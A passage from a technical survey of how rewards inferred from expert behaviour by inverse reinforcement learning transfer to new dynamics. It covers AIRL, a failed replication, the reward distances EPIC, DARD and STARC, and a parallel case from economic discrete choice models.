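apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the set reveals, and d* compares the noise in the demonstrations with the information they carry. The bound requires that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and that m is not too large. It does not grow with the number of available dynamics. The corresponding bound for a learner that keeps cycling has that number in the place of d_U. For dynamics outside the set, there is a further error from directions that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

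In the first experiments, each set contained ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and the learner saw 100 expert trajectories. The table gives the loss in the worst of 1000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The first column is for training environments that all differed from one another to a similar degree, and the second is for sets in which some environments were much more alike than others.

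| Method | Similar degree of difference | Unequal differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier active method (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the differences were unequal, because cycling wasted demonstrations on environments that revealed nearly the same thing. The variant without a warm-up did best, but the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not explain why active choice beat cycling here. In a random environment, at most one direction per state stays hidden, so d_U is at least about 80, but there are only ten environments. The proven bound is therefore better for cycling.

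In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a policy that copied the expert's actions, which shows how much the hidden directions matter.

In a second experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. When it chose actively without a warm-up, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could reach no goal. If the expert wanders at random there, the learner can infer that all the cells the expert can reach have the same reward. All these environments are small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

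### Replacing the second environment by an assumption

Often an expert is available in only one environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The learner also has transitions from the target environment, but no rewards or expert behaviour from it. One expert's behaviour does not determine v, so the paper assumes that the average reward in each state is known for some reference policy. In a medical problem, the assumption might be that giving no treatment has zero reward in every state.

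In the original two rooms, assuming that b always has a reward of zero singles out the first reward. If the agent has the second, the learner still infers the first and predicts that the agent will press a in room 1 with probability 0.73 after the swap, when the true probability is 0.34. More data would not correct this error. Hao and colleagues take the assumption as given and study how to estimate well under it.

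The obvious method is to solve an equation for the reward in the source environment, then use this reward to solve the Bellman equation of the target environment. With limited data and computing time, the first solution is inexact, so the learner solves the second equation with an inexact reward.

The coupled method solves both equations together as a minimax problem. It searches for value functions that satisfy them, while test functions put weight on the states and actions where the equations fail. If the source solution is off by δ, the source equation is off by −(I − γ₁P)δ, where P contains the transition probabilities under the reference policy. Multiplying by the inverse of I − γ₁P gives −δ, which is the correction the target equation needs. Hao and colleagues prove that the coupled method makes this correction automatically, to first order. Both methods still have errors from estimating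 the dynamics of the two environments.

Hao and colleagues also bound the loss of the resulting policy, assuming that the true solutions are among finitely many candidates and that the data cover the states and actions that matter. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data from each environment. The two-stage method has the same rate, and they do not claim that coupling is better in every finite sample.

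They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. The target environment differed from the source in its dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target. At the lowest target entropy weight, 0.05, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The loss fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570 at a weight of 0.2 and from 0.0554 to 0.0546 at a weight of 0.4.

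A variant started from the two-stage solution and learned a correction to it. This variant estimated the target values about as well as full coupling, but its reward estimate was much worse, with a mean squared error of 18.6, compared with 4.8 for full coupling and 5.6 for the two-stage method.

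## Simulations of changed dynamics: what transferred rewards did

A learner who can watch an expert in only one environment may assume that the reward depends on the state alone. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduces a learning method based on this assumption and tests the learned rewards in simulations after moving a wall or disabling a robot's legs.

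### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The method, AIRL, trains a policy and a classifier in turn. The classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier takes for the expert's. The classifier scores each transition with

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

After training, the learner keeps g as the reward and discards h, which acts as a potential.

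Without this split, f could be any function of s and a, and training would ideally end with f(s,a) = log π(a|s), where π is the expert's policy. By the formula for soft-optimal policies, this equals the true reward plus averaged potential shaping, with the expert's value function as the potential. Under new dynamics, this learned reward has the error calculated earlier for averaged potentials.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled from a set of dynamics if it has the same soft-optimal policy as the true reward under every transition function in the set. They prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior is disentangled from all dynamics if the true reward is also state-only and the training environment is decomposable, meaning that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if both can follow the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links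 connects them.

Links between states matter because a hidden change in a state-only reward must be potential shaping, averaged over next states, that doesn't depend on the action. If each action in a state always leads to the same next state, the potential must be equal in any two states that can follow the same state. So if all states are linked, the potential is constant, and so is the change in reward.

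The bicycle's corridor meets the condition only because the bicycle can stay in A. An agent that must move left or right at every step around a ring of four positions does not meet it. The agent alternates between odd and even positions, so no odd position is linked to an even one. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward in odd positions and subtracting 1 in even ones does not change the agent's decisions. If the agent can later stand still, the same change gives it a reason to stay in an odd position forever.

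The theorem needs a stronger condition when transitions are random. Suppose every action takes the agent to either of two rooms with probability ½. The rooms are linked, but a bonus for being in room 1 cannot affect behaviour, so the learner may infer that the agent prefers the wrong room. The published proof fails in this case because it assumes that equal average potentials imply equal potentials. The theorem should instead require the condition given earlier for state rewards in a single environment, that only constant functions have the same expected next value for every action. The two conditions are equivalent when transitions are deterministic.

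According to a second theorem, a reward disentangled from all dynamics must be state-only. This holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action. The proof's counterexample covers this case by swapping the destinations of two actions, much like the earlier left-right problem. The theorem fails for rewards that depend on the next state, because adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics.

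### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where actions earned a reward in only one state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new transition matrix. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the policy trained on it under the new matrix was only slightly better than acting at random.

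The next experiments used two simulated control tasks. In the maze, a point had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a goal during training, and around the right side during the test. In the other task, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. In each changed environment, the learner had to train a new policy using the reward carried over from the original environment.

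The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier design whose classifier takes whole trajectories as input, and GAIL, which copies the expert's policy without recovering a usable reward. The scores are means of five runs, and higher is better.

| What the ant used after the change | Score |
|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −44.8 |
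| Policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but with the alternatives it did not move forwards. In the maze, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. The copied policy scored −29.9, and GAN-GCL scored −40.2 when its reward could depend on the action and −41.8 when it could not. Rewards that could depend on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

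Restricting the reward to the state isn't enough if the algorithm learns badly, as the GAN-GCL results show. Fu and colleagues found that GAN-GCL already did poorly in the original tasks. The restriction can also lower performance when the dynamics don't change. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1839.8 when the reward depended on states and actions but only 891.9 when it depended on states alone.

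### A replication that failed before the dynamics changed

Gleave and colleagues later ran AIRL on the same maze task with an existing open-source implementation, training it five times and keeping the best result. The policies trained alongside the rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the state-action version. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards got returns of only −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze, so the rewards failed even with the wall in its original position.

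Fu and colleagues had mentioned a related difficulty. A reward at the end of adversarial training may suit only the transitions of the current policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch. They reduced the problem by training the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds. They also used a linear function for the reward, while the replication used a neural network with two hidden layers. Either choice may have contributed to the different outcomes. Gleave and colleagues did not try to improve AIRL because they were testing ways to compare rewards. A more favourable follow-up, *oIRL* (2020), extends AIRL to policies built from longer sequences of actions and reports that its rewards generalise in complex transfer tasks.

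### Reward error and optimisation error

A low score after transfer can mean that the reward is wrong or that the training algorithm failed to find a good policy for it. The total loss is the sum of

- reward error: the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward;
- optimisation error: the true return of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward minus that of the policy that training actually found.

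Reward error is never negative, but optimisation error can be, because an algorithm that optimises a bad reward poorly may do less harm than one that optimises it well. A program can calculate both errors in a small environment with known dynamics, but not in the robot tasks, where nobody knows which policy is optimal for the learned reward.

A common control is to train the same algorithm on the true reward. In the changed maze, Gleave and colleagues got an average return of −6.59 over nine runs with this control, and −5.04 with a reward learned from preferences between trajectories. No reward can have a better optimal policy than the true reward, so the difference of about 1.6 must come from optimisation error or chance. A gap of that size is therefore weak evidence of a reward's quality. State-only AIRL's return was about 16 below the control's, which is harder to explain by optimisation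 error or chance.

The same control for the disabled ant scored 315.5, compared with 130.3 for the AIRL reward. Some of this 185-point gap may still be optimisation error, because rewards with the same optimal policy can differ in how easy they are to learn from.

Another check on the replicated AIRL rewards is to compare the learned reward earned by the new policy with that earned by the policy trained alongside the reward. If the new policy earns less, the optimiser has missed a better policy. If it earns more but still does badly on the task, the learned reward favours bad behaviour. Gleave and colleagues suspect the rewards are at fault, since they may be reasonable on the original policy's transitions but wrong on those that a new policy tries.

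### Comparing rewards without training a policy

A distance between rewards avoids optimisation error because it needs no trained policy. EPIC, the distance of Gleave and colleagues, first removes potential shaping. Let M(s) be the average reward for leaving s, when the action and the next state are drawn at random without regard to the dynamics. EPIC replaces R(s,a,s') with

R(s,a,s') + γM(s') − M(s)

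minus a constant. Adding a potential Φ to the reward lowers M(s) by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so the potential cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which positive scaling does not affect.

Two rewards on a three-by-three grid have the same optimal policy when moves are reliable. If the agent often slips, the optimal policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cliff with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, so it reveals a difference that a policy test with reliable moves would miss.

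Gleave and colleagues also calculated EPIC distances from the true reward in the original maze and then trained policies in both mazes. In the table, "Regression" is a reward that a network learned from examples labelled with the true reward. "Mirage" is a reward they designed to produce misleading test results. It equals the true reward except near one remote position, where it is larger than at the goal. The sample of transitions came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour, and the returns are means of nine runs.

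| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Mirage | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distance separated the rewards that worked in the changed maze from those that did not, but it did not order the rewards within each group. The test covered only six rewards and one moved wall. The distance also depended on which transitions were sampled. When they all came from the expert, the distance for Mirage was only 0.00005, because the expert never went near the remote position.

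Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the loss from using the wrong reward under any dynamics, provided that the sample covers the transitions that optimal policies make. The bound is

16K‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K grows as coverage gets worse. For 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.9, the distance is then multiplied by at least 64,000. No two policies can differ by more than 20 in return, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.0003. Even the regression reward, which transferred well, was much farther than that from the true one.

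### Distances that use the dynamics

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. A learned reward may have arbitrary values on these transitions because they never occurred in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed DARD, which takes next states from a model of the dynamics. Like EPIC, DARD removes potential shaping and scale, but it evaluates the reward mostly on transitions that can occur.

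The experiment on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, repeated the whole procedure five times. Policies trained on a regression reward had an average return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for policies trained on a preference reward. EPIC placed the regression reward slightly farther from the true reward (0.182) than the preference reward (0.165), although the regression reward produced better policies. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward.

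These policies ran under the same dynamics that DARD used for the comparison, so the experiment doesn't test transfer. One of the rewards equalled the true reward with potential shaping on possible transitions and was random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD and 0.529 under EPIC. Policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the true reward, so DARD's distance was accurate for the unmodified Reacher arm. If a change in the arm made some of the noisy transitions possible, EPIC's large distance would be the more useful warning. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

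DARD can also mislead when nearby transitions have almost equal rewards, because it then mostly measures noise. In the maze with small time steps, it gave a regression reward a distance of 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. When each time step was five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.016.

EPIC has trouble with missing transitions too. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calculates that EPIC's adjustment reduces a potential's contribution to γ times the difference between the potential's average over current states and its average over next states. This remainder is constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation. But if the data contain only some transitions, the averages for different states are taken over different next states. The remainder then varies between transitions and can affect the distance.

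STARC, the distance from the theorems on wrong transition functions, also ignores successor redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a version that replaces M in EPIC's formula with V, the value function of any fixed policy, such as random behaviour:

R(s,a,s') + γV(s') − V(s).

It averages this over next states under the dynamics, then divides the result by its size. A learner can estimate both the average and its size from samples, without knowing the transition probabilities.

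Skalse and colleagues compared measures of the distance between rewards, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. For each pair, they calculated how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation between distance and this loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

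Like the Reacher test, this one measured the distance and the loss in the same environment. STARC's guarantee of a small relative loss also holds only in the environment where the distance is measured. In the earlier example where rewards of 35 and −115 replaced two rewards of 5, the STARC distance is 0 when the probability of the first outcome is 0.8, but the agent chooses wrongly when that probability is 0.79. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the transition function of the environment where the reward will be used, which requires at least samples from it.

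| Distance | Changes it ignores | Uses the dynamics | Test against policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | scaling, potential shaping | no | original and changed maze |
| DARD | scaling, potential shaping | yes | unchanged dynamics |
| STARC | scaling, potential shaping, redistribution | yes | unchanged dynamics |

Estimating STARC from samples can be inaccurate in large environments. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a potential-shaped copy was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. Noise raises the estimate because the estimate sums absolute differences. The estimates were still in the expected order, with 1.26 for a reward with an extra target and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward.

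### A firm with resaleable equipment

Economists face the same problem when they infer payoffs from people's decisions and predict the effects of a policy change. In a dynamic discrete choice model, an agent repeatedly chooses between a few actions, and random shocks make its choices uncertain. With a standard type of shock, the choice probabilities are those of a soft-optimal policy, so the payoffs are ambiguous in the same way. Researchers often resolve the ambiguity by assuming that one action has a payoff of zero in every state. Hao and colleagues made a similar assumption about their reference policy.

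Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive conditions under which data determine the response to a given change, even if they leave the payoffs ambiguous. A working-paper version illustrates this with a monopolist's decision to enter a market and a model of agricultural land use. In each application, the data determine some predictions but not others.

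For example, suppose a firm can buy equipment for 10, earn 1 in each period it operates, and resell the equipment for 10 when it leaves the market. The payoff is −10 + 1 = −9 for entering, 1 for staying in, 10 for leaving and 0 for staying out. With γ = 0.9, delaying a resale by one period costs 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the profit for that period. The firm is therefore indifferent between operating and not operating, so with an entropy bonus of weight 1 it operates with probability 0.5 whether or not it already owns equipment.

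An economist who sees these choices but not the resale price might assume that leaving has a payoff of zero. This amounts to averaged potential shaping with a potential of 10 for owning equipment. The payoff becomes −9 + 9 = 0 for entering and 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 for staying in. With all four payoffs at zero, the predicted probability is again 0.5.

| Change | Probability of operating, true payoffs | Probability of operating, assumed payoffs |
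|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subsidy of 1 per operating period | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fire destroys the equipment after 20% of operating periods | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The assumption does no harm when the subsidy changes, because the subsidy adds the same amount to both versions of the payoff. Fires change the dynamics, so a firm that operates now risks losing equipment worth 10, an expected discounted loss of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. The assumed payoffs omit this loss because they contain no resale value.

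A change in payoffs can also expose the assumption. If the government pays a fifth of the equipment's price, the probability of entering rises to about 0.74 under the true payoffs. In the economist's version, the subsidy has no effect because entering is already free.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that data determine an exact answer for only a narrow set of such changes, so they study what they can still learn from the data about the others. For the firm, if the resale price could plausibly be anything from 0 to 10, the predicted probability of operating with fires would lie between 0.14 and 0.50.

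### How far a simulation can generalise

Simulations can measure how large failures are and how often they occur in a given kind of environment. If a reward works in all 100 randomly drawn environments, its failure rate for environments drawn in the same way is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The sample size for this estimate is the number of different dynamics tested. The five runs with the disabled ant all used the same injury, so they show how much training varies but not how often the reward would work with other injuries.

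No finite set of tests can guarantee that an unrestricted reward is safe under untested dynamics. Suppose an action can lead to x, y or z. One test environment gives an even chance of x or y, and another gives an even chance of x or z. Adding 1 to the reward for x and subtracting 1 from the rewards for y and z leaves the expected reward unchanged in both. In a third environment, where the action always leads to x, the same change raises the expected reward by 1, and a larger change of this kind raises it by more. Such a change exists whenever an action has more possible next states than there are test environments.
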